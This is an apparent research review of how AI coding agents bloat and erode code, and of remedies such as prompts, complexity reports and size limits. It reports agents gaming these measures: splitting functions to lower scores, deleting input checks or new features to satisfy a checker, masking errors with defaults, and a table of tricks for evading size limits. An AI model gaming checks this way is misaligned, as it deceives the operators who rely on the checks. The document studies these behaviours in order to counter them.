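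The median time was 136 minutes for code written with AI and 173 minutes for code written without it. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.56), and its 95% interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The trial had enough participants to detect a large effect reliably but only a 17% chance of detecting a small one. About half the participants took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates.

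The trial is also weak evidence about bloat from autonomous agents. It took place in late 2024, mostly with tools that complete code or answer questions, and Borg and colleagues saw nobody hand the whole task to an agent. Most of the AI users wrote changes of ordinary length, which their successors could read in full. Four of them did add more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody without AI added more than 660.

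People who have to maintain code they didn't write can also understand it less well. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. One group used an agent that edited the code directly. The other group used a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group finished faster and more accurately, but scored much lower on questions about their own code.

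All the students then extended their games without the agent, adding a new way to win and a reset button. The agent's users did slightly better because they started from working programs. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, the agent's users did worse. That comparison is less reliable than the main result because the choice of tool affected the accuracy of the first version. Students also understood their programs better when the agent had written simpler code. Simpler code may therefore help, but much of the loss came from not having written the code, and deleting lines wouldn't give students the knowledge they would have gained by writing it.

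In open-source projects, agents' files don't seem to need constant repair. Sawada and colleagues followed 508 files by agents and 508 by people, from the same 100 projects, for at least six months. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many changes as the human files. Bug fixes made up 12% of all later changes to the agents' files, against 17% for the human files. People made 83% of the changes to the agents' files.

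This agrees with Kraishan's finding that agents' merged changes needed no more follow-up per line than human ones. But Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may avoid files they find hard to understand, and that some files may be unused. Neither would be a sign of good code. Reviewers at firms with agents also ask for more changes before merging, and this extra work doesn't appear in a file's later history.

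### Bad error handling in large outages

The strongest evidence that bad error handling is dangerous predates coding agents. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many computers. It classed 48 as catastrophic because all or most users lost access or data. In 92% of those, the software had detected a non-fatal error and then handled it incorrectly.

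Many of the mistakes resemble those programmers now complain about in agents' code. In a quarter of the catastrophic failures, the handler ignored the error or only logged it, as the price lookup does. One such handler, in the database HBase, logged a failure to split a large table in two and carried on. HBase had already removed its record of the old table but hadn't created the new ones, so the data was lost. In another 8%, a handler meant for one serious error caught every kind and shut the system down over a minor one.

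In all but one of the 48 cases, the developers had checked for the error but handled it poorly. More checks of the same kind would not have prevented these failures.

Yuan and colleagues started from failures and didn't count the errors that the systems handled correctly, so the 92% figure doesn't give the chance that a careless handler will cause an outage. That chance is probably tiny for most handlers. Error handling was also at fault in only 25% of the failures that weren't catastrophic. People wrote all this code, so the findings show how much harm a bad handler can do, but not whether agents write more of them.

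A controlled experiment with later tasks could easily miss this kind of harm, because a handler that loses data only when a table fails to divide will pass every test that doesn't trigger that failure. Yuan and colleagues found that simple tests of the error-handling code would have exposed the mistakes behind 58% of the catastrophic failures.

### Which of these costs fewer lines would reduce

Cutting lines helps only where the lines themselves are the problem. In SlopCodeBench, the size of a program predicted how expensive the agent's next step would be, and people also have to read the code. Merging two copies of a date parser means the next bug needs fixing only once. Shorter code is a reasonable aim for an operator whose agent's code works but whose bills keep rising, although the 29% saving in a codebase with more lines suggests that clearer structure can matter more.

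The larger measured costs came from code that did the wrong thing, and the number of lines is a poor guide to repairing such code. Deleting the agent's keyword search in the cluster program would have let the failure reach the calling function. But the agent that accepted two lists needed to add a check it had left out. Yuan and colleagues show repairs for three careless handlers, including the one in HBase, and the developers added code in all three.

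An agent under pressure to save lines could therefore make these problems worse. It might shrink the codebase by deleting the check that rejects bad input or replacing a proper error with a one-line default. Running the tests of all earlier tasks after every change, as Pan and colleagues recommend, would catch inherited failures while they are still easy to trace. Catching the rest requires tests that deliberately cause failures, for example by disconnecting the database or requesting an item that doesn't exist.

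## Asking for simpler code and reporting complexity during the run

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent, before it starts, what kind of code to write. An operator can also measure the code while the agent works and add the results to its transcript. An operator can do both without access to the model's training, but the agent may not comply.

### Two prompts for tidier code

Orlanski and colleagues reran SlopCodeBench on three OpenAI models with two new prompts. The "anti-slop" prompt adds a list of things to minimise, starting with "extra defensive checks or try/catch blocks that are abnormal". The list also covers variables used only once, comments a person wouldn't write, trivial wrappers, heavy nesting and long if/else chains. The prompt forbids "god functions", which do far too much, but also discourages "a ton of helper methods".

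The "plan-first" prompt contains almost the same list and sets out four steps: plan the work, write the simple solution, make sure it is correct and covers all edge cases, then refactor.

| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Fully correct checkpoints | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Ordinary | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | $0.73 |
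| | Plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% | $0.68 |
| GPT 5.4 | Ordinary | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% | $0.83 |
| GPT 5.5 | Ordinary | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% | $1.61 |

Both prompts made every model's code less eroded and less verbose, and the anti-slop prompt had the larger effect. With that prompt, the verbosity of GPT 5.5's code fell from 0.32 to 0.21, close to the human repositories' average of 0.19. Its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average of 0.34.

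However, GPT 5.5's fully correct checkpoints also fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, or from 29 of the 196 to 18. Each figure comes from a single run, and because every checkpoint repeats the tests from earlier ones, a few early mistakes could account for much of the fall. The fall was smaller, from 28.1% to 24.0%, when only the tests for new features were counted. But the prompted agent got fewer checkpoints fully right in five of the six comparisons and tied in the sixth, so the prompts probably do reduce correctness somewhat.

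An agent told to avoid extra checks might leave out one that the hidden tests require. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents given the plan-first prompt were told to cover all edge cases, and they lost more checkpoints on average than agents given the anti-slop prompt.

The specific list may matter. When Kadam tried general quality instructions on several models, a code checker found more maintainability problems in the single-attempt results.

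### Starting level and rate of decay

A rough description of how an agent's code changes over a SlopCodeBench problem is

erosion = starting level + rate of decay × number of checkpoints

The prompts mostly lowered the starting level of erosion. Erosion still rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, and only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with better code than it began with. If erosion keeps rising at that rate, GPT 5.5's code under the anti-slop prompt would take about 21 checkpoints to rise from 0.21 to 0.49, its average under the ordinary prompt. No problem in the benchmark has more than eight checkpoints, but an agent that changes a codebase every day would soon lose this advantage.

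Each checkpoint began with a fresh copy of the prompt, so the agents didn't forget it between checkpoints. From the second checkpoint on, the anti-slop prompt also included an instruction to "focus only on adding in the new features", which may have discouraged agents from reworking old code. But code also decayed under the plan-first prompt, which has no such instruction and explicitly calls for refactoring.

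Bohr (2025), in *Show and Tell*, found some evidence that instructions can limit code growth. In 160 sessions using four different prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a small data-checking tool and then extended it. Instructions to write minimal code and examples of minimal code both shortened the first version. In the second version, code from the examples-only prompt grew substantially, while the instructions limited growth. The study tested only one extension, so it provides little evidence about growth after fifty extensions.

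Bohr's instructions also banned defensive coding "unless explicitly required", yet they led to a higher proportion of defensive code. The rest of the program may have shrunk proportionally more than the guards did. Orlanski and colleagues didn't count guards separately, so neither experiment shows that a prompt reduces them.

Agents can also become less likely to follow an instruction as a session goes on. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) used the file that Claude Code reads at the start of a session to tell it to begin every new or modified function with a particular comment. Across two coding projects, the odds that the agent obeyed fell by about 5.6% with each further function it wrote. At a constant rate, that would more than halve the odds over 15 functions. However, much of the decline came in the first three or four functions, and McMillan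 noticed the pattern only while analysing the data. The length of the file and the position of the rule made no detectable difference.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents generally follow files like AGENTS.md, but that these files make tasks take more steps and cost more without significantly changing how many succeed. This suggests keeping them short. For long sessions, *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) recommends short reminders just before the points where an agent tends to go wrong, instead of relying on instructions at the start.

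### A complexity report after every change

A reminder can also include measurements of the code the agent has just written. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) tested this in *Metrics-in-the-Loop* by modifying a harness. After each turn in which the agent changes code, the harness measures the changed functions and adds a short message to the transcript before the model's next turn.

The complexity report lists every changed function with a cyclomatic complexity above 6, worst first. In one run, it listed a function called `attrib` that the agent had just written, with its location, its complexity of 18 and the limit. A separate coverage report lists functions with new or edited lines that the agent's own tests don't run. The target is zero such lines.

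Both reports end with the same general advice: read each changed function, simplify nested logic, move separate jobs into named helpers, merge repeated branches, test error paths and preserve behaviour. They also warn against pointless one-line wrappers and state that correctness comes first.

Any improvement might come from this advice, or merely from interrupting the agent after every edit. Chapados and colleagues therefore compared five conditions:

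| Condition | Message after each code change |
|---|---|
| No feedback | None |
| Reminder | General advice only |
| Complexity | Complexity report and advice |
| Coverage | Coverage report and advice |
| Combined | Both reports and advice |

The experiments used three Python benchmarks and four models: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In Commit0, agents rebuild 25 libraries from their specifications. In SWE-EVO, they make 35 updates across six existing projects, each bringing a project to its next release. The third benchmark was SlopCodeBench, with 35 of its 36 problems included.

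### How far erosion fell

The reminder column in each pair shows the change from no feedback to the reminder, and the report column shows the further change from adding complexity scores:

| Model | Commit0, reminder | Commit0, report | SlopCodeBench, reminder | SlopCodeBench, report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −0.002 | −0.123 | −0.202 | −0.428 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −0.021 | −0.120 | −0.180 | −0.529 |
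| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.078 | −0.070 | −0.383 | −0.045 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.036 | −0.266 | −0.133 | −0.692 |
| Pooled | −0.020 | −0.112 | −0.191 | −0.246 |

The complexity report lowered erosion for every model on both benchmarks, and none of the 95% intervals includes zero. But for Haiku on SlopCodeBench, the reminder accounted for about nine tenths of the reduction. It left erosion at 0.046, so the report could lower it only a little further.

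Haiku also distorts the pooled figure of −0.246. Pooling gives more weight to more precise estimates, and Haiku's small effect has by far the narrowest interval, so it gets about three fifths of the weight. A plain average of the four models' effects is −0.42. The figures for individual models are more useful to an operator, because the pooled one describes none of them well.

With the complexity report, average erosion on SlopCodeBench stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint, so the report prevented the decay that the anti-slop and plan-first prompts only postponed. This is partly because of the limit Chapados and colleagues chose. Erosion counts only functions with complexity above 10, so an agent that keeps every function within the limit of 6 has zero erosion. The near-zero scores therefore mainly show that the agents complied. By the end of the SlopCodeBench runs, 94% to 97% of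 the functions named in the reports met the limit. With the reminder alone, which doesn't mention a limit, only 4% to 18% of the over-limit functions that agents edited ended up meeting it.

The effects on SWE-EVO were much smaller. The pooled reduction was 0.0037, against an average starting erosion of 0.33, and reductions were statistically clear for only two of the four models. Most of the code in those projects existed before the agent started, and the complexity report covers only functions that the agent changes. An operator with a large, tangled codebase can therefore expect slow progress.

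### Whether the reports cost correctness

Chapados and colleagues conclude that feedback can simplify code without making it less correct. They detected no change in the share of hidden tests passed for any single model on any benchmark, but the intervals are wide. On SlopCodeBench, the interval for Haiku with both reports runs from a loss of 15.9 percentage points to a gain of 4.3.

Pooled results from the four models suggest that the combined reports cause a small loss on SlopCodeBench, estimated at 1.7 points (interval −3.6 to +0.1). A second analysis, which fits all four models' test results jointly, gives an odds ratio of 0.82 (interval 0.70 to 0.96). At that ratio, an agent that passes 75% of the tests with the reminder would pass about 71% with both reports.

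Accounting for missing runs strengthens the suspicion. Across all five conditions, 82 of the 1,400 SlopCodeBench runs are missing from the analysis. The estimated loss becomes 4.0 points if these runs are scored as zero and 2.3 points if they are given another unfavourable value, and neither interval includes zero. The estimates for the combined reports on Commit0 and SWE-EVO are positive, at 3.1 and 2.7 points, but both intervals include zero.

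The complexity report alone looks safer. Its pooled effect on SlopCodeBench was a gain of 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to +1.8, and it lowered erosion about as much as the combined reports did. The coverage report may therefore explain any loss, perhaps because writing extra tests uses up a limited token budget, though the experiment didn't test that explanation.

The result also bears on whether tangled code makes later features harder to add. Each SlopCodeBench agent extends its own program, yet agents with almost no erosion passed no more tests at the final checkpoint than agents with more. Chapados and colleagues expect a benefit to appear in much larger codebases, which is plausible but untested. The agents may also have lowered the erosion score without making the code much easier to change.

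### How much of the gain came from splitting functions

An agent can meet a limit of 6 by splitting a function, as in the earlier example where a split reduced erosion from 0.72 to 0 without removing a decision. To measure how much of the improvement came from splitting, Chapados and colleagues recalculated erosion as if every function called from only one place were part of its caller. They did this for the code written with the reminder and for the code written with the reports.

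Most of the reduction disappeared. On Commit0, 3% to 46% of it remained, depending on the model and whether it received one report or both. On SlopCodeBench, 8% to 18% remained for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna. With the complexity report, for example, Luna's reduction shrank from 0.692 to 0.063. Haiku kept a larger share, but its reduction was tiny to begin with.

This is proxy gaming in the sense that the score improved much more than the code did, but the agents weren't necessarily trying to cheat, since every message included advice to move separate jobs into helpers. The recalculation also undoes useful splits, including some that the libraries' original authors made, so it doesn't show what share of the splitting was pointless. A manual review of the 20 largest reductions by DeepSeek and GLM found that 17 divided the code into named, testable concepts, though those 20 may not be typical.

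Total branches are a better measure of how much simpler the programs became. On SlopCodeBench, the complexity report modestly simplified the programs, reducing branches by 14% to 16% for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna, and lines of code by 3% to 7%. On Commit0, Luna's branches fell by 16%, while DeepSeek's and GLM's hardly changed and their programs grew by 3% to 4%. Those two models mostly responded to the report by splitting the same logic into smaller functions.

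Whether the rearrangement is worth having depends on the code, as Trivedi and Schmitt's mixed results from breaking up functions suggest.

### Deleting code to satisfy a checker

Agents can also satisfy a report by deleting the code it flags. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted defects in 25 pull requests and gave Claude models a list of findings from a commercial checker. The findings concerned broken project rules, such as a forbidden dependency between two parts of a program, rather than complexity. Giving the models these findings raised the share of runs with a working repair from 26% to 69% for the smallest model, Haiku 4.5, and from 45% to 93% for the largest, Fable 5.1.

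The checker also warned agents when they removed a file that the pull request had added. When Wynter switched off that warning, agents removed the new feature more often. Out of 125 runs per model, the number in which this happened rose from 7 to 19 for Haiku 4.5, from 2 to 29 for Sonnet 5.5 and from 0 to 17 for Fable 5.1. Even with the warning on, in 8 of 70 apparent repairs in Python, the agent kept the file but removed the new behaviour inside it. It deleted an input check to get rid of a forbidden import, and no other code performed that check.

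A checker can also lead an agent to miss problems that the checker doesn't report. In one pull request, four calls to a function were broken, and the checker reported only one. Haiku 4.5 fixed only that call in four of its five runs, although it had repaired the defect every time without the checker. Wynter's company sells the checker, which is a reason for caution about the repair rates, but less so about these failures, since they reflect badly on the product.

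Kadam found a similar gap between a checker's score and other judgements of the code. Sending a code checker's findings back to the model removed more than 60% of the maintainability problems the checker counted. But for all four models tested, a language model judge rated the revised code lower than code chosen from several independent attempts at the same cost.

### Why coverage feedback raised erosion

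On its own, the coverage report made code structure worse on SlopCodeBench. Compared with the reminder, it raised erosion by 0.067 for DeepSeek, 0.056 for GLM and 0.108 for Luna. This cancelled about a third of the reminder's benefit for DeepSeek and GLM, and about four fifths for Luna. The most likely reason is that a target of zero untested lines leads the agent to focus more on writing tests and less on the advice about structure in the same message, though Chapados and colleagues don't establish the cause.

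Agents did respond to the target. Among functions that DeepSeek edited while some changed lines were untested, coverage later rose for 95% with the report and 17% with the reminder. The share of hidden tests passed didn't detectably change. The report also slowed the runs, because the harness reran the agent's whole test suite after each change. On SlopCodeBench, the reruns added between a third and nearly half as much time as the model took.

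Even so, coverage is the only one of these measurements that could draw attention to error masking. The price lookup that returns 0 has a complexity of 2, below the limit of 6, so it would never appear in a complexity report. A coverage report would list the lines in its exception handler unless a test made the database fail. But the agent could remove those lines from the report by writing a test that disconnects the database and expects a price of 0, which would leave the handler fully covered but still wrong.

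### Choosing a prompt, a reminder or a report

A prompt suits short jobs, where the code won't be kept long enough for decay to matter much. It needs no new software, although the two SlopCodeBench prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by an average of 12%. The operator should name specific habits to avoid and list the failures the program must still handle. Given what happened to GPT 5.5, the operator should also compare results on hidden tests with and without the prompt.

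In longer sessions, it makes sense to remind the agent after each change. This may be enough for a model like Haiku 5.5, but it can also lead to needless work. When Wynter asked agents to review and fix five pull requests that had nothing wrong with them, they changed code in 64% to 100% of runs. Agents told to fix the checker's findings made no changes when the checker found nothing, though the different instructions may explain part of the difference in results.

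A complexity report is worth adding when large functions keep growing despite the reminder, particularly in a new codebase that agents will extend many times. It adds little to token use, since the feedback messages made up only about 1% of the tokens processed. The coverage report is best left out unless testing is the main concern, and the operator should watch total branches as well as erosion.

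If the main complaint is swallowed errors, a complexity limit is the wrong tool. An operator could instead give the agent a report listing each new handler that hides an exception, and ask it to justify or remove each one. None of these experiments included such a report, so the operator would have to try it first, using hidden tests that make dependencies fail.

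## Setting a hard limit on code size

An automatic check enforces a size budget by rejecting any change that exceeds it. This leaves an agent less choice than a prompt, which it can ignore, or a complexity report, which lets it decide what to change. Teams usually run the check when the agent commits its work or just before merging the change into the main codebase. The limit can apply to each function, file or change, or to the whole codebase.

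No published controlled trial appears to have tested a line limit on coding agents. The case for size budgets rests on older coding standards, measurements of human-written code and reports from teams that use them, so any particular number is an untested starting point.

### Short functions with required checks

The best-known limit on function length comes from *The Power of Ten* (2006), in which Holzmann proposed ten rules for safety-critical code while working at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). JPL's C standard for flight software cites these rules. One rule limits a function to what fits on a printed sheet of paper, or about 60 lines. The next requires an average of at least two assertions per function. An assertion is a check for a condition that should never occur, such as a negative price.

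The assertion rule excludes much of the paranoid code that programmers complain about. When an assertion fails, the function must take explicit recovery action, such as returning an error to its caller. An assertion also breaks the rule if an analysis tool can prove that it never fails, which would rule out many checks that an object exists one line after the code that created it. Another rule requires programmers to check the values that functions return. A programmer who ignores a return value must mark that choice in the code and, in doubtful cases, explain it in a comment.

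In Holzmann's example, an assertion and its recovery action take three lines, so two such checks take up a tenth of a 60-line function. Because the checks are compulsory, a programmer can't shorten a function by deleting them all. Holzmann reports "encouraging results" at JPL but gives no comparison, and the rules were for human programmers.

A limit on function length would have stopped the command-line function in SlopCodeBench from growing long before it reached 240 lines, but it would not catch the seven-line price lookup that returns 0. An agent can also meet the limit by splitting a function. Trivedi and Schmitt note that this spreads the complexity over more functions without eliminating it.

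A limit of 40 to 60 lines per function is reasonable for most code. *Clean Code In Practice* (2025) examined code from Apache, Google and Microsoft and found that most functions had no more than 40 lines. A team could also measure its own well-reviewed code and choose a limit that nine in ten functions already meet. Some long functions are harmless, such as a `switch` with one line for each of 80 currencies. The team can exempt these by name, with the reason written next to the function so that reviewers see it.

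### Limits on files

Agents can write very long files. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), a single agent running GPT-5.6 Sol built its own version of the program delta and put all 7,728 lines in one file. A group of agents running the same model split its version into 22 files.

Long files take more tokens to review. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) studied 465 pull requests by agents and found that a code-quality score predicted how many tokens an AI reviewer would use. The association disappeared once the study controlled for file size. The paper suggests that poor structure increases token use by making files longer. However, the data couldn't separate badly organised files from files that are long for harmless reasons, such as data tables.

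*Beyond Human-Readable* (2026) argues against copying human limits on file size, because an agent needs a separate tool call for each file it reads. It recommends dividing code according to what the team tests, deploys or works on separately. Code split into small files can also still be interdependent. The original delta has 76 files, but 49 of them, with 83% of the lines, have circular dependencies on one another.

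*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team whose product consists entirely of code written by Codex. Automatic checks enforce a maximum file size, and their error messages include repair instructions for the agent. Lopopolo doesn't give the maximum or compare the results with those from a codebase without one. Even with the limit, the codebase grew to about a million lines in five months, including documentation and tools.

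Agents Playbook's *File-size Budget*, a practitioner's guide, does give numbers:

| Type of file | Maximum lines |
|---|---|
| React component (a piece of a web page) | 300 |
| TypeScript or Python logic | 500 |
| TypeScript tests | 800 |
| Go | 800 |
| Rust | 1,000 |

Documentation and data files have no limit. The guide gives no measurements to support these figures, but its advice on adjusting them is sensible. The limit is too loose if reviewers can't read a file in one sitting. If agents keep creating folders of parts inside folders of parts, either the limit is too tight or the component has too many jobs.

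### Limits on a single change

A limit on the size of each change is meant to stop agents from rewriting far more code than a task needs. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted small bugs in 400 short Python programs, so they knew the smallest repair for each. One bug could be fixed by changing a single line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, mostly to validate inputs, convert data types and handle missing values. Both repairs passed the same five tests.

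Needless guards are only part of the excess code that a hard size limit would catch. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) used two language models to judge why agents' working changes were longer than the human solutions. The models flagged verbose code in about 60% of the longer changes, work beyond the task in 50% to 65%, and overly defensive code in 20% to 30%.

One way to choose a limit is to look at the size of developers' changes in the SWE-Maintain benchmark. The median change had 17 lines outside test files, and a quarter had 39 or more. A 39-line limit would therefore reject about 75 of the 300 good human changes.

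The limit would probably reject more changes in ordinary work than in Pan and colleagues' data, which excluded commits that mixed unrelated changes and came mostly from small projects. In Kraishan's data, the median human pull request changed 52 lines, so more than half would have failed. New products need even larger changes. OpenAI's million lines came from about 1,500 pull requests, an average of nearly 700 lines each.

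A team would do better to take its last few hundred accepted changes, separate bug fixes from features, and set each group's limit at the length that 90% of its changes stay within. The count should leave out test files, or the agent can save lines by writing fewer tests. It should also leave out generated files.

A change above the limit should go to a reviewer with a short explanation from the agent, because many of these changes will be wasteful but some won't. Zhu, Lim and Kan audited 100 of the largest working repairs and found unnecessary edits in 82% of the cases they could decide. The rest of those cases were valid alternative fixes.

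A script can help the reviewer by removing one piece of the change at a time and rerunning the tests. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) calls a change "1-minimal" if every such removal makes a test fail. But a necessary guard that no test triggers will also look removable, so the script should only suggest deletions. The reviewer should also run it on some human-written changes for comparison.

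A limit on the size of each change can't stop slow growth. An agent can still add 30 needless lines every day, or submit one large change as three small ones. The limit also misses excess code in small functions. The programs in the bug experiment averaged about ten lines, so a model could rewrite a whole function and add several guards without reaching 39 lines.

It makes sense to try a prompt before setting a hard limit. When Zhu, Lim and Kan simply asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible, excess editing fell by about a third and the share of working repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. However, the bugs they tested needed at most two changed lines.

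### Limits on the whole codebase

A limit on total size is the only size limit that reliably rewards an agent for merging duplicate code in different files, such as two date parsers. It is also the hardest to set, because a growing product needs more code. A fixed maximum will eventually block a useful feature, and the agent may make room by deleting something that users need. Giving each planned feature an allowance for new code is safer, as is setting a size target for a clean-up period when nobody adds features.

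Saplin describes such a clean-up in *Debloating The AI-Grown Codebase*. Saplin had built a media player entirely with AI and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce its line count over a long weekend. The app shrank by 32%, from 19,772 lines to 13,509. All 335 tests passed at the end, the app still ran on Android and Linux, and the agent had fixed two hidden bugs. The agent found real bloat, including a placeholder subsystem that was connected to the rest of the app but did nothing.

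This is one programmer's report, and not all of the reduction came from deleting code. The agent moved debugging tools out of the shipped app and replaced custom logging code with an outside library. Saplin considers both changes worthwhile, but in each case some of the code still exists elsewhere. The app also can't shrink below the size of the platform files that every such app needs, and Saplin warns that an agent will start making pointless changes if it has to keep cutting near that minimum.

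A codebase can stay small without an enforced maximum. *KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes a coding agent that wrote its own core of about 1,850 lines. Its prompt includes instructions to write minimal code and fix root causes. The count covers five core classes but not the editor extension built on them, so it doesn't show how large the whole product is.

Another approach is to require a benefit for each added line. Fortune (2026) describes autoresearch, which Karpathy built so that an agent could run experiments on training a language model. The agent edits the training code, runs it for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model improves. Karpathy also instructs the agent to consider simplicity. Under his instructions, a tiny improvement that adds 20 lines of hacky code is probably not worth keeping, but the same improvement from deleting code is. The agent should also keep a much simpler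 version that performs about equally well.

The rule works without a maximum because autoresearch has a numerical score to weigh against the extra lines. Most software has no such score. For example, an error message for a missing product may be worth ten lines even though it improves no benchmark score.

### A ratchet for code that is already too long

An old codebase will break any sensible limit on the first day, so Agents Playbook recommends a ratchet. The team records the length of every oversized file, and the check then fails if a recorded file grows or if any other file exceeds the limit.

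Suppose the limit is 500 lines and orders.py has 1,200. An agent can edit the file as long as the result is no longer than 1,200 lines. If the agent cuts it to 900, the recorded length should also fall to 900. Agents Playbook updates recorded lengths only during deliberate clean-ups, so another agent could add the 300 lines back before the next one. Lowering the recorded length automatically after each merge would prevent this.

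The ratchet doesn't limit the growth of files that start below the maximum. A hundred files of 200 lines could each grow to 500, adding 30,000 lines without a failure. The ratchet also makes small repairs to large files harder. An agent that needs five lines to fix a bug in orders.py has to remove five others, and it may remove a check that the program needs. The team should allow a small increase when a change comes with a test that failed before the repair and passes after it.

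A ratchet also doesn't make anyone remove the excess code that already exists. Agents Playbook suggests choosing a few of the largest files each quarter and breaking them up. Lopopolo's team used to spend every Friday cleaning up after its agents, then replaced this with background agents that look for rule violations and propose small fixes.

### When the shorter code is worse

The main objection to size limits is that hiding a failure often takes less code than repairing its cause. Suppose a shop imports price lists from its suppliers, and the import crashes on the German price "19,99" because Python expects a decimal point. An agent can stop the crash by adding three lines around the existing conversion:

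```python
try:
    price = float(text)
except ValueError:
    price = 0.0
```

A proper repair has to take account of how each supplier writes numbers:

```python
def parse_price(text, supplier):
    if supplier.uses_decimal_comma:
        text = text.replace(".", "").replace(",", ".")
    return float(text)
```

This function is short, but the program also has to store the new setting, fill it in for existing suppliers, let staff change it and report prices it can't read. If the whole repair takes 40 lines, a 39-line limit would reject it and accept the handler, which gives away the supplier's products.

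In the earlier model of guards and repairs, tests had to catch 18% of the passing guards to make repair the better strategy. If a size limit also blocks a quarter of the repairs but none of the guards, the repair success rate falls from 70% to 52.5%, and tests have to catch 38% of the passing guards. This is a pessimistic case because it assumes the agent can't shorten its repair or ask for an exception.

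The objection is a good reason to pair a size limit with a ban on error masking. Under the ban, the check rejects any new handler that hides an error or returns an invented value, unless a maintainer has approved it. It would reject the three-line handler but allow code that reports an unreadable price. In an old codebase, the team can apply a ratchet to error-masking handlers too, so that their number can only fall.

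A pattern search won't catch everything. The agent could write

```python
price = float(text) if "," not in text else 0.0
```

which contains no handler and is even shorter. Hidden tests are therefore necessary as well. One test should import "19,99" and expect a price of 19.99, and another should import a word and expect an error. The ban is still useful for failures that the test writers didn't think of.

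The size check should come last. If a change passes the hidden tests and masks no errors, exceeding the size limit should lead to a review, not an automatic rejection. A reviewer would then spend a few minutes on the 40-line repair, while the handler would fail an earlier check and not reach review.

### How agents get around a size limit

Practitioners describe several ways of meeting a limit without simplifying the code:

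| Evasion | Described by | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting `dashboard.tsx` into `dashboard.tsx` and `dashboard-2.tsx` | Agents Playbook | Ban numbered file names and check that each part has its own job |
| Renaming an oversized file so that its record no longer applies | Agents Playbook | Compare the contents of files as well as their names |
| Packing more logic into each line | Agents Playbook, Saplin | Run a standard formatter before counting, and limit complexity too |
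| Moving code into folders that the count skips | Saplin | Count every folder and keep a short list of exemptions |
| Deleting comments, documentation or tests | Saplin | Count code separately and stop the agent from editing existing tests |
| Deleting a check on input | Wynter | Add hidden tests with bad input |

These accounts show what can happen but not how often it happens. Agents Playbook says its examples come from production but gives no counts. Saplin saw the agent delete comments for easy progress but lists most of the other tricks only as obvious risks. Wynter's agents deleted the input check to satisfy a rule about imports, though a size limit would give them a similar incentive.

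Some of the countermeasures have gaps. Agents Playbook detects renamed files by fingerprinting their contents, but changing one character changes the fingerprint. A check that measured how similar two files are would be harder to fool.

Moving logic into an outside library is harder to judge, because it can be an improvement. Saplin thinks the logging library was better than the code it replaced. But in one case Lopopolo's team had Codex write a small helper instead of using a public package, so that the agent could read and test all of it. A line limit favours the library in both cases, so a reviewer should approve each new dependency on its merits.

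Configuration files create a similar loophole. Agents Playbook doesn't count JSON data files, so an agent could move 200 lines of pricing rules into one and appear to have deleted them. The rules would be just as complicated and probably harder to test. Neither Saplin nor Agents Playbook reports an agent doing this, but reviewers should check for it when the code shrinks and the configuration grows.

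As a safeguard, Saplin makes the agent stop every few steps and sort its reductions into structural ones and easy ones. If most are easy, the agent has to report that, or report that no real reductions remain. Saplin found that without this rule, the agent kept drifting towards easy cuts. But the safeguard relies on the agent to judge its own work, so someone else should check a sample of the deletions.

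### Experiments with similar limits

*SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on code limits. It tested 31 models on ordinary programming problems with up to five extra rules that a program could check. One rule limited the number of branches in each function, typically to between two and four. Others covered line length, documentation and error handling.

With five rules, the models' pass rates fell by an average of about 6% on practical tasks and 7% on competition problems. These are relative drops, so a model that solved half the practical tasks would lose about three percentage points. When the best model received all five rules together, it obeyed all of them on fewer than half of the tasks.

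The result suggests that a size limit might reduce correctness a little, but it is weak evidence for any particular limit. Zhong and colleagues combined 30 rules and didn't isolate the effect of the branch limit. The models date from 2025 or earlier and wrote short programs without an agent's tools. The models were also only asked to follow the rules, and no check made them try again after breaking one.

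*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) separates the effect of enforcing a token limit from the effect of announcing it. Some agents had a hidden limit, some were told the limit, and some had a limit but were given an irrelevant sentence as long as the announcement. A trial of line limits couldn't copy this design completely, because the harness can stop an agent that runs out of tokens, but an agent has to know about a line limit to write shorter code.

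### A trial for one team

A team can test a limit on its own code by running the same agent twice on each of about 100 tasks, once with the limit and once without. Both runs should use the same starting code, model, instructions and hidden tests. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) used this paired design to compare rules about running code, testing each rule on the same 200 tasks so that differences in task difficulty couldn't distort the comparison.

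The tasks can come from changes the team has already merged. They should include some where the developers' own solution exceeded the limit, because the limit is most likely to do harm on those tasks. The team should choose the limit using a different set of changes.

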